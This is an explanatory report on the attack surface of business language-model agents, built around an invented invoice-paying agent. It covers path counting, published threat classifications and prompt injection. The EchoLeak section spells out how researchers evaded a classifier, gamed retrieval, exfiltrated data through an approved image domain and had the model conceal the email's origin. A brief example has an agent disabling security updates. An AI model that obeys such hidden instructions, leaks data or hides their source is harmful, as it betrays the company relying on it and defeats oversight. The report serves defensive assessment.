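# The attack surface of language-model agents in businesses

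## What agents, generative components and attack surfaces are

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a large language model, a program that generates text, chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. It acts through tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, query a database, send a message or release a payment. Businesses also use these models as generative components, which write one part of a larger program's output, such as the summary of a complaint or a database query that answers a question in plain English. In either role, the model often reads text that people outside the company wrote, and its output then affects the company's systems. A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can put data in, take data out or cause an action. Each mailbox, document store or payment system that a company connects to a model adds to that set.

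Large companies have been making these connections quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, which ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 with 1,719 participants. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their employers were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. The survey defined an agent fairly strictly, as a system that acts in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on its own. But the figures rely on respondents' descriptions of their own employers. They also give little indication of how many agents can handle money, because "scaling" covers agents that file internal documents as well as those that pay suppliers.

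The running example is an invented wholesaler that receives several hundred supplier invoices a week by email. Its accounts-payable agent opens each message, reads the attached invoice, looks up the supplier and the purchase order, and either schedules a payment or passes the invoice to a clerk.

### How a model draws its output

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to course slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025), the model computes the probability of each possible next token from the text so far, then samples one token from that distribution. The new token is added to the text and the process repeats. A short email therefore takes a hundred or more draws, each of which affects all the later ones.

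At each step the model produces a score, s, for every token in the vocabulary. A function with the name softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and a setting, the temperature T, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the leading candidate:

p(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Suppose that the next token determines what happens to an invoice, and that only three candidates matter: "pay" with a score of 3, "hold" with 2 and "reject" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. Halving the temperature raises the probability of "pay" to 88 percent, while doubling it lowers that probability to 55 percent. A company that ran the same invoice through the model ten times at temperature 1 should therefore expect about three runs to end in "hold" or "reject". Such a system is called stochastic, meaning that it can give different outputs for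 the same input because it draws them from a probability distribution.

The obvious remedy is to set the temperature to zero, but on a shared server this generally doesn't make the output reproducible. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. The online lesson *Chapter 11 · Sampling* describes this as deterministic and reproducible, which is correct mathematically. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 answers at temperature zero to a single prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model, a large open one from the Qwen family, returned 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but from the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight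 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on the load at that moment. The batch size affects how the processor splits up its sums. A different split gives slightly different scores, which can change the winner when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the model's calculation normally repeats exactly if the whole batch repeats. The variation comes from other customers' traffic, which no single customer can see or control. Many engineers had previously blamed parallel processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order.

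The company also wrote processor routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and with these all 1,000 answers were identical. The routines were slower, though. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvement to the routines. A provider could therefore offer reproducible output if it accepted slower processing. Some customers can't set the temperature to zero. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many providers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 from the AI developer Anthropic ignores temperature settings, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same behaviour for Claude 5 Sonnet.

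The importance of this for security is easy to overstate. The Feynman experiment used one harmless question and did not measure how often batch effects would change a payment decision. Reproducible output is also not necessarily safe. If a model always treats the same invoice in the same way, an attacker's invoice that succeeds once will succeed every time, and changing one word of an invoice makes it a new input. Variation does make it harder to be confident in a system, because one correct run is weak evidence that the next will be correct, and an outsider who can send many invoices has many chances to get a wrong decision.

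### One turn of the agent loop

A model on its own only emits text. The program around it, which developers often call a harness, turns some of that text into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, the coding agent of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, and it carries over to invoices with little change:

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will read before its next output. This includes the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the request or event that started the task, here the arrival of an email.
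2. The model generates output from that context. The output is either a closing message or a tool call, which names a function and supplies its arguments, for example "open attachment" and a file number.
3. The harness executes the call, using whatever rights the company has given the agent.
4. The harness appends the result to the context, in this case the full text of the invoice, and queries the model again.
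5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

Bolin calls the whole run, from request to closing message, a turn, and one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so an invoice that the agent read at its second call is still in the context at its fortieth. Codex replaces the context with a shorter representation of the conversation only when it nears the model's limit.

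Codex assigns each message in the initial prompt a role, which is, in decreasing order of priority, "system", "developer", "user" or "assistant". Unlike file permissions, which an operating system checks before allowing access, these roles only indicate how much weight the model should give the content. The model receives the instructions and the invoice as one sequence of tokens, and its next tool call depends on the whole sequence. A designer can't simply remove the invoice's influence, because the agent needs the invoice to pay the right amount.

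### Chatbots, components in fixed workflows, and agents

A plain chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it. If the wholesaler's clerk asks the chatbot whether an invoice looks correct and gets a bad answer, the company loses money only if the clerk acts on it.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, divides systems that act into workflows and agents, according to what determines the next step. A workflow follows a path that programmers have written in code, with the model filling in parts of it, while in an agent the model directs the process and selects the tools as it goes. The wholesaler could have built a workflow. Ordinary code would detach each invoice and call the model once to extract the supplier, invoice number, amount and bank account. The code would then compare those fields with the purchase order and the supplier record, and queue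 a payment only if they matched. Hostile text in an invoice might corrupt a field, but it could not make the program search the mailbox or write to another supplier, because the code contains no such steps. The agent, by contrast, could use any tool on its list after reading any document.

Many real systems fall between these designs. Anthropic describes a pattern called routing, in which a model classifies an incoming message and code sends it down one of several fixed paths, such as those for general questions, technical support or refund requests. Each path is predictable, but the wording of the message helps determine which one is taken, and one of them pays out money. A generative component can also have far-reaching effects if another program executes what it writes, such as a database query.

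Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that works, and says that for many applications a single model call with relevant documents and examples in its context is usually enough. It recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warns that they cost more and that their errors can compound. Anthropic sells model usage, so its advice to use less of it is somewhat more credible. Most invoices are predictable, so the wholesaler's extra exposure mainly gets it help with the rest, such as part-deliveries, credit notes and suppliers who reply with a question. Whether that is worth it depends on how many such cases there are and what a clerk costs, and a company should work this out before it connects the payment system.

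### Measuring an attack surface

Much of the security field relies on the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, cause an effect on it or extract data from it. The definition includes points where no one has yet found a flaw, which makes it useful for assessing a system before anything has gone wrong.

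Researchers have tried to put numbers on the idea. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed comparing two versions of a system by counting attack opportunities instead of known bugs. Wing and Pratyusa Manadhata then developed a more formal measure. It starts from a program's entry and exit points, the places where data comes in from outside or goes out, and sorts the resources that an attacker could use there into methods (the program's functions), channels (such as network connections) and data items (such as files). Each resource contributes the ratio of its damage potential, d, to the effort, e, that an attacker must spend to use it. The attack surface is the set of totals:

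( Σ d(m)/e(m) over methods, Σ d(c)/e(c) over channels, Σ d(x)/e(x) over data items )

A function that runs with an administrator's rights has high damage potential. If only a logged-in manager can call it, an attacker also needs a lot of effort to use it, which lowers the ratio of damage potential to effort.

An agent can raise this sum even if nobody adds a function or widens its rights, as an example with invented ratings shows. A conventional invoice portal has two functions. Any supplier can upload an invoice, which can do little harm (damage 1, effort 1), but only a finance manager with a login can release a payment (damage 10, effort 10). The total for methods is 1/1 + 10/10 = 2. If an agent holds both functions, an outsider still has no login, but he can email an invoice whose text will reach the model that calls the payment function. If this cuts the effort from 10 to 2, the payment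 function contributes 5 and the total rises to 6. The effort rating of 2 is a guess, because the true effort depends on how often the model follows instructions in hostile text, which varies from run to run and may change whenever the provider updates the model.

Manadhata and Wing's measure assumes that an analyst can list a program's interfaces, that each interface has stable rights and access requirements, and that the code fixes which inputs can reach which functions. An analyst can still list an agent's interfaces, because the harness must hold a definition of every tool. The last assumption fails for agents because the model determines the route from input to function as it runs. A better unit for agents is the source-to-action path, a route by which text from one source can influence one consequential action. Five sources and four actions make up to twenty paths, whereas counting each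 source and action once gives nine.

The older methods are still useful. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that every component of an agent widens the attack surface. It also argues that companies should handle AI security within their existing security frameworks, because these systems are still software running on networks. That seems right for the inventory and for access rights, but those frameworks help less with the effort term, for which a company has to test the model itself.

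### Attacks, and failures without an attacker

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its operator's instructions. It is direct when the attacker writes to the model, for instance in a supplier help chat, and indirect when the text is in content the model reads during a task, such as an invoice. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden prompt leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

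Agents also do harm without an attacker. The same guidance treats unintended behaviour separately from malicious exploitation, and gives the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime and which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. The wholesaler's agent could read "1.250,00", the German notation for 1,250, as 1.25, or pay an invoice twice because the supplier sent a reminder. In the payment log, such an error can look exactly like a successful attack, because both can appear as a valid call under the agent's own credentials for the wrong amount.

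Accidents and attacks differ in how often they happen. Accidents happen only as often as invoices that the agent mishandles arrive in the ordinary post. An attacker looks for such an invoice and sends it again, perhaps to every company that uses the same product. An accident can also lead to an attack. A supplier who notices that an innocent reminder got him paid twice has learned something about the agent, and he may send the next reminder in order to be paid again.

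## Listing an agent's inputs, actions and trust boundaries

An assessment of the wholesaler's exposure starts with an inventory. The assessor first finds every agent, then records what each one reads and can do, who can write to each source, and where the trust boundaries are. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different rights, such as when a supplier's email enters the company's mail system. Finally, the assessor links each source to the actions available to the agents that read it. Anything the assessor overlooks at the start will be missing from every later step.

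### Finding the agents

The IT department's register of approved software is the obvious starting point, but it is rarely complete. A clerk can connect an AI assistant to her mailbox in a few minutes by accepting a consent screen, and that assistant then reads the same supplier emails as the approved agent.

Credentials are a better guide to which agents a company is running. An agent needs an account, a key or some other permission before it can read a mailbox or release a payment, so the administrators of the mail, document and payment systems can list what has access to each. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that companies keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that is not in it. When an unregistered agent stops working, its owner will probably come forward. Checking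 credentials misses an agent that uses an employee's own login, because the agent's activity looks like the employee's. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber advises giving every agent its own account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes that each registry entry hold the agent's identity, capabilities, owner, version and level of trust, and that the company complete it before the agent goes live.

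Surveys suggest that few companies have such a list. Most of the figures come from vendors, several of which sell monitoring or security products, and they don't all measure the same thing. In WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), 70 percent of respondents were using or piloting agents, and only 18 percent of those said security had formally inventoried and approved all of them. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software company AvePoint, found that 21.1 percent of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. Bowling's *Shadow AI Agents* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that 82 percent of enterprises had unknown agents running. The last two figures may differ because the questions were different. A company that has just discovered unapproved agents can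 account for them, but could still truthfully say that it had had unknown ones.

Other surveys count agents or tools instead of companies. Bowling also describes a poll of 200 chief information security officers by the vendor Nokod, in which security teams could track 44 percent of the AI applications, agents and automations that business staff had built. Another vendor, Gravitee, had the polling firm Opinion Matters survey 750 executives and 919 technical staff at companies already familiar with AI. According to Shadow AI Watch, 85.6 percent of agents in that survey went live without full approval. That figure includes agents with partial approval and agents approved by a team other than security, so it is not the share that staff installed in secret.

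Employees are better placed than their security departments to know what they have installed. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US, at companies with more than 500 staff. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that 49 percent of them used AI tools their employer had not approved. More relevant here, TechIntelPro reports that 51 percent connected unapproved tools to other work systems. That is presumably 51 percent of the people who used unapproved tools, since only 49 percent of respondents used any. If so, about a quarter of all respondents had made a connection. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* describes a larger survey, by the computer maker Lenovo, of 6,000 full-time employees in twelve countries at organisations with at least 1,000 workers. Between a fifth and a third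 of them used AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.

Both employee surveys covered AI tools in general, many of which are chatbots that can't take actions. The surveys are a good reason for the wholesaler to search for unregistered agents, but it can't use them to estimate how many it will find.

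### Recording what each agent reads and can do

For each agent, the assessor lists the text sources, the tools, the credentials behind the tools, any memory, and the recipients of its output. The wholesaler's accounts-payable agent has five text sources:

| Text source | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Supplier emails | Anyone who has the accounts department's address |
| Invoice PDFs | Anyone who can attach a file to such an email |
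| Web pages that the agent opens to check a supplier's details | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there |
| Notes in the vendor record | Clerks, suppliers who fill in the remarks box on the registration form, and the agent itself |
| Employee requests | The wholesaler's staff |

Outsiders can therefore write to every source except the employee requests. The agent can take four actions: change a supplier's bank details, schedule a payment, send an email, and save a note to the vendor record. Its recipients are the suppliers, the bank and the clerk who handles referred invoices. Its memory is the vendor record, because a note it saves today will be in its context when the same supplier next sends an invoice.

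For each credential, the assessor should record what the key permits, which may be much more than the tool's description suggests. A tool named "pay approved supplier" may use a key that can pay anyone. The assessor should also date the inventory, because the list of actions can grow without any change to the agent's code. As Darapaneni and colleagues point out, some agents discover tools while they run, by reading descriptions that a tool server advertises.

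The vendor notes are the easiest source to misjudge because suppliers wrote them but they sit in the company's own database. Mobility Engineering's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* has a category for such text, "untrusted data items", which are roughly stored data that an attacker can see and that the system reads or writes at its boundary. The assessor should classify each source by who wrote the text, regardless of where it is stored.

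It also helps to consider which outsiders might write to the agent's inputs. The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Dehghantanha, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who uses the agent directly from a malicious content provider, who controls something the agent will read and may never use the agent himself. An attacker may also take over a service that the agent trusts. If he breaks into a supplier's mailbox, his messages come from an approved address. Allowing the agent to read only known suppliers' emails therefore reduces the number of possible writers but doesn't exclude all outsiders. A stolen staff password would likewise give an outsider access to the employee requests.

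Once the list is complete, the assessor can mark the trust boundaries. Dehghantanha puts one where outside content enters the context and another where the model's output reaches a program that will execute it. On this view, the model is an untrusted code generator, and other software must check its output before anything runs. Darapaneni and colleagues make a similar point about tool calls. Because each call passes from the model to a tool with its own permissions and side effects, they recommend the precautions engineers already take when one computer calls a function on another: authenticating the caller, validating the arguments and limiting the effect.

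The wholesaler therefore has trust boundaries where the agent reads incoming mail, the web and the vendor record, and where it makes payments and sends mail. A less obvious boundary lies inside the company. If a warehouse worker who has no right to change a supplier's bank details asks the agent to change them, his request crosses a boundary when the agent acts on it with its own credentials.

### Joining sources to actions

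Outsiders can write to four of the agent's sources, and each source can influence four actions, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 paths that an outsider could use. For example, an attacker could write in an invoice PDF that the supplier has moved banks, and the agent might then change the supplier's bank details. Text on a web page might lead the agent to email the wholesaler's price list to a competitor. Employee requests add four more paths, but an attacker needs an accomplice or a stolen password to use them.

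A path belongs on the list unless something outside the model blocks it. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and this is the right assumption for an inventory. A good model will refuse many hostile instructions, but its refusal rate should be reported with the test results.

A summariser, by contrast, is a generative component that reads one document and shows an employee a shorter version. It has no actions, so it has no outsider paths, even if its documents come from a thousand strangers. This holds only if the program that displays the summary treats it as plain text. If the program also loads images from addresses in the summary, it sends requests to outside servers, which gives the component an action that its designers may not have noticed.

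### Whether the surface grows as a product or a sum

Darapaneni and colleagues claim that when developers add tools, memory, credentials and other connections to a model, the attack surface "grows with the product of the additions rather than their sum". If this is correct, the tenth connection is far more dangerous than the first, but they offer no derivation or data.

Let s be the number of sources that outsiders can write to and a the number of actions an agent can take. If one context holds text from all the sources and the model can call all the tools from it, there are s × a paths from a source to an action. Suppose a wholesaler's agent has four sources and four actions, and the wholesaler adds a supplier chat window and a tool for issuing refunds. The total number of sources and actions rises from eight to ten, while the number of paths rises from 16 to 25. The product also fits a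 summariser with no actions better than the sum does, because such a summariser has zero paths however many sources it reads.

Memory has a particularly large effect on the number of paths because it is both a source and an action. Without the vendor notes, the agent would have three outsider sources and three actions, which make nine paths. With the notes, it has four of each, which make 16. A developer who adds the notes so that the agent can remember a supplier's preferred invoice format probably won't expect them to add seven paths.

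The result changes if the designer separates the contexts. For several contexts with no text passing between them, the total is the sum of the separate products:

paths = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

Two contexts, each with two outsider sources and two actions, have a total of eight paths from source to action. Four contexts with one source and one action each have four paths, and a fifth would add one more. The attack surface then grows in proportion to the number of contexts, which is why separating sources and actions also serves as a defence.

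Dividing the work among several agents isn't enough to separate the contexts, however, as an example in Darapaneni and colleagues' own book shows. A government office handles citizens' grievances with three agents. One reads the complaint and its attachments, another drafts a response, and the third can issue refunds of up to 5,000 rupees. A scanned attachment contains hidden text that orders a refund. The reading agent includes the order in its summary, the drafting agent treats it as part of the file, and the request reaches the agent that can issue refunds. Although there are three contexts, free text passes between them, so the attachment can still trigger a refund. An assessor has to trace where text passes between agents and should not assume that each box on the architecture diagram is isolated.

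The claim is also wrong if taken literally. A credential is neither a source nor a separate action. A more powerful credential makes an existing payment path more damaging but doesn't add a new path, so the number of credentials multiplied by the number of tools has no clear meaning.

Even the product of sources and actions is too small, because it leaves out combinations of actions. Darapaneni and colleagues note that a file reader and an email sender are each harmless alone but can steal documents together. The accounts-payable agent's four actions form 12 ordered pairs of different actions, which gives 48 two-step routes from the four outsider sources. Most are useless to an attacker, but a change of bank details followed by an ordinary scheduled payment is useful, and the payment will look correct to anyone who checks it against the altered record. It is better to search for such pairs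 than to report the total.

The product rule therefore describes one common design well, in which a single agent reads everything and can use every tool, but a company can choose a design for which the rule is false.

### What a path count leaves out

A count gives every path the same weight, although a false note about a supplier's opening hours costs much less than a payment to a criminal. According to Mobility Engineering, the formal model establishes that, for the same attacker, a larger attack surface leads to more potential attacks. That is a statement about opportunities. To get from there to money, an assessor would need something like

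expected yearly loss = Σ_i Σ_j n(i) × p(i,j) × d(j)

where n(i) is the number of hostile texts that arrive through source i in a year, p(i,j) is the share of them that cause action j, and d(j) is the damage each time. With invented figures, ten hostile invoices a year, a 1 percent success rate and a loss of £40,000 give £4,000. Two hundred hostile web pages that produce a £20 nuisance 5 percent of the time give £200. The count treats these paths as equal. The formula is simple, but a company will seldom know n, and it can estimate p only by testing.

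Dehghantanha proposes another measure, Privilege-Escalation Distance, which is the smallest number of steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

PED = min dist(u, π), over all untrusted inputs u and privileged actions π

Suppose that an invoice enters the context, the model requests a payment, and the payment system schedules it. This route has a distance of three. If a clerk must approve each payment, the route grows to four steps, but the agent's overall distance stays at three as long as it can change bank details without approval. The measure helps expose the shortest route that the company has left unguarded. However, each step counts as one unless the assessor assigns weights, so a clerk who telephones the supplier adds no more distance than a clerk who approves everything.

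### Three published classifications

An inventory that a company draws up alone will have gaps, and published classifications can help the company find them. These classifications differ mainly in what they lead an assessor to look for in an attack, such as a hostile invoice that causes the accounts-payable agent to change a supplier's bank details and then pay the attacker.

Dehghantanha's classification sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, the entry point, the preconditions, the route and how long the effect persists. Here a malicious content provider seeks fraud, and the route runs from outside content through the model to a tool. The preconditions are the most practical part, because an assessor can check them against the inventory. They include access tokens that are too broad, memory that the agent can write to, and sources that nobody has vetted. An assessor can also use the entries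 on persistence to check whether an attack ends with the session or survives in a memory, a document index or a stolen token. The survey reviewed the full text of about 40 of roughly 100 candidate works. Its evidence for attacks through tools and retrieval is mostly peer-reviewed, but its evidence for defences against threats that involve several agents or a system's whole lifecycle comes largely from preprints. The classification's main gap is accidents, such as an agent that pays twice because of an innocent reminder, since its categories are built around adversaries.

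The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners does cover accidents. It divides risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Behaviour includes misread instructions and unintended shortcuts. Accountability concerns whether anyone can later establish what happened and why, which a list of paths can't show. In one scenario, similar to the wholesaler's case, a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, and the company reviewed its permissions only when it first deployed the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool, uses the agent to approve payments, and leaves logs that look legitimate because every action ran under the agent's trusted identity. An assessor should therefore add the date of the last permission review to the inventory and check whether the logs record which document preceded each payment.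 The five categories are too broad to identify particular paths, and the guidance refers operators to more specific catalogues for detailed threat modelling.

One of those catalogues comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced its list for agents, which is separate from the one for language-model applications. The entries are short, memorable names for ways things go wrong, such as goal hijack, tool misuse, memory poisoning and cascading failures. These categories overlap. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines goal hijack as malicious content altering an agent's objectives and says tool misuse can result from "poisoned inputs", so the hostile invoice fits both. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP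 Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates tool misuse with an attacker who tricks an invoice-processing agent into emailing sensitive documents to outsiders, which could equally be a goal hijack. A company that adds up its findings by category may therefore count one weakness twice.

Hundreds of people contributed to the OWASP list, and a board of experts reviewed it. The list represents what practitioners worry about but doesn't measure how often each failure occurs. The launch post describes the risks as "not theoretical", yet it names an example for only six of the ten. The four without one are identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, and human-agent trust exploitation.

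That last entry covers an agent that persuades a person to approve something harmful by giving a confident, polished explanation. It is still worth including, because an assessor who thinks only about tools would probably miss it. The wholesaler's inventory lists the clerk as a recipient of referred invoices. If she approves changes of bank details based on the agent's summary, the text of a hostile invoice can influence her decision too. The assessor should record what she sees before she approves and whether any of it comes from a source that the supplier can't write to.

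## Instructions hidden in emails, documents and web pages

The inventory shows which outsiders can write text that the accounts-payable agent will read. Whether the agent acts on that text depends on how well its model distinguishes the operator's instructions from everything else it reads. Current models make this distinction only through learned behavior, and an attacker can look for wording that makes it fail.

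### How an invoice joins the company's instructions

Before each step of the agent loop, the harness joins the instructions, requests and tool results into a single sequence of tokens. It uses a chat template, a fixed pattern specific to each model, which Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, describe. For the wholesaler's agent, the sequence looks roughly like this:

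1. a marker that opens the system message, followed by the company's standing instructions and the descriptions of the tools
2. a marker for the user's message, followed by the notice that an email has arrived
3. a marker for the assistant, followed by the model's own call to open the attachment
4. a marker for a tool result, followed by the full text of the invoice
5. a second marker for the assistant, after which the model begins to generate.

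The markers are also tokens, from a reserved part of the vocabulary. A carefully built harness encodes any imitation of a marker as ordinary characters, so a supplier can't end the tool result early by typing one into his invoice. But the model may follow instructions in the invoice even without a fake marker, because a marker only indicates what kind of text follows it.

To score the next token, the model repeatedly combines information from the tokens before it, in a calculation that engineers call attention. Each earlier token j gets a weight

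w(j) = exp(r_j) / Σ_k exp(r_k)

where r_j is the model's own estimate of how relevant that token is at this point. An exponential is always positive, so every word of the invoice gets some weight. Hofer and colleagues point out that a malicious instruction in a tool result passes through the same attention calculation as a legitimate one, and that nothing in the model's architecture separates the two.

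The separation that does exist comes from training models to give a command less effect after a tool marker than after a system marker. Suppose an agent's next token determines what it does with an invoice, with invented scores of 4 for scheduling the payment, 2 for referring it to a clerk and −2 for changing the supplier's bank details. At temperature 1, the change of bank details has a probability of 0.2 percent. Without the training, a hostile sentence in the invoice would raise that score to 1 and the probability to 4.2 percent. The training limits the rise to a score of −1, which gives 0.6 percent. An attacker who sent 200 such invoices would still have about a 69 percent chance of at least one success, if each draw were independent. With greedy decoding, all 200 would fail, but if the attacker found a wording that raised the score above 4, it would work almost every time.

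The attacker's task is therefore a search for wording. Hofer and colleagues write the context as C(x_fixed, x_adv), where x_fixed is the material that the attacker doesn't control, x_adv is his text, and C is the step that embeds his text in the rest. He wants

x*_adv = arg max P(y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv))

which is the text that makes his preferred output, y*, most probable. The fixed part actually helps him. It already contains the tool descriptions, so he can ask for a change of bank details in plain English and leave the model to work out which function to call.

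### Why SQL injection has a cure

Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem in databases. Programs send commands to most business databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in a visitor's text between two quotation marks. If that text contains a quotation mark, the database treats the mark as the end of the data and reads the rest as part of the command. This is called SQL injection, and at its worst it lets a stranger copy or alter a whole database through a text box on a web page.

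Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and the database works out the command's structure from that. It then treats the text only as a value, so even if the visitor types valid SQL, the database searches for it as if it were a surname.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. A language model has no grammar that separates commands from values, as a database does, so any sentence in its context can affect the next token. Developers can mark the invoice as data, train the model to prefer the operator's instructions, or screen the invoice for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions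 and data on a technology that lacks it. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, since an attacker can always rephrase.

David C proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that has legitimate rights and is tricked into using them for someone who doesn't. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. But he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so he thinks a company can reduce the risk but can't remove it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that this isn't a problem to solve once and move on from.

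David C writes that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and elsewhere that the risk can't be mitigated at all. His argument supports the first, weaker claim. It concerns current models and doesn't prove that nobody could design one with separate channels for instructions and data. It also concerns only the model, not the system around it. The fixed workflow that the wholesaler could have built resembles a parameterised query, since a hostile invoice can only corrupt a value in it. An agent can help with awkward invoices but lacks that protection.

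SQL injection took a long time to become rare, even though a fix was available. According to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because many websites had by then been built around SQL and few of them were protected. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the early research. In 2022 Perez and Ribeiro described how injected text could redirect a model to the attacker's task or make it reveal its own instructions. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues gave the first full account of indirect injection and showed that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules.

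EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed how hidden instructions could affect office software. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025. Ravia (2025) gives the finders' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

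The attack began with an email, which could come from any address. Microsoft screened incoming text for prompt injections with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The researchers got past it by wording their instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient. The email never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI, so it resembled ordinary requests between office workers.

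The email then had to reach the model's context. Copilot uses retrieval, meaning that it fetches stored documents relevant to the employee's question and adds them to the context. Retrieval systems commonly turn the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and fetch the passages with the highest cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A short email on one subject would match only a few questions. The researchers therefore wrote a long one, with sections on common office topics such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated their instructions under each heading. If the system split the email into passages, each would match a different set of questions. They had also considered altering letters at random to spread the passages more widely. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, which represent text as numbers, such changes reduced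 the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7. But they couldn't tune the changes to Copilot's retrieval because they didn't know how it worked. Ravia reports that the simpler method of repeating the instructions worked for questions on various topics, but doesn't give a success rate.

Once Copilot had fetched the email, the attacker's instructions and the company's information were in the same context. The instructions were to pick out the most sensitive item in that context, which could come from the chat history or any file Copilot had fetched for the conversation, but not from the company's other files. An employee who asked about the canteen would therefore probably have exposed less than one who asked about a merger. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data, and compares it to a program with few privileges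 using those of a more privileged program.

Getting the data out took the most work, because Copilot couldn't send email. The researchers had the model write a link to their own server with the stolen data in the address, so that any request for that address would deliver the data. Copilot removed ordinary external links from its answers but missed a less common way of writing them. A link still needed a click, so the researchers had the model write an image instead, which the browser would fetch automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, so the browser blocked it. But one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, and the researchers used it to pass the data to their server. The researchers also wrote in the email that its "recipient" should never refer to it, on the pretext of compliance, so Copilot's answer didn't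 reveal where the instructions had come from.

Like the summariser whose display loads images, Copilot needed no tool for sending data, because the program that displayed its answers provided one.

EchoLeak is accurately called "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The term can mislead, though, because the attack worked only if the victim asked Copilot a question that caused it to fetch the email. Someone who uses Copilot every day would very easily meet this condition.

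According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published its advisory on 11 June. Sophos' *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs* notes that the advisory appeared a day after Microsoft's monthly batch of patches. Customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no setting that administrators could have used to stop the attack before the fix.

The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2025-32711. GCVE (2025), a database of software flaws, reproduces two severity scores for it, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both treated the attack as easy, with no account or user action needed. They disagreed mainly about whether the flaw let an attacker go through one component to reach resources protected by another authority. Microsoft said it did, which fits the finders' account better, because an email from outside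 the company reached information inside it. Microsoft also counted a small effect on data integrity. The higher score is more credible because a vendor has little reason to exaggerate the severity of its own flaw.

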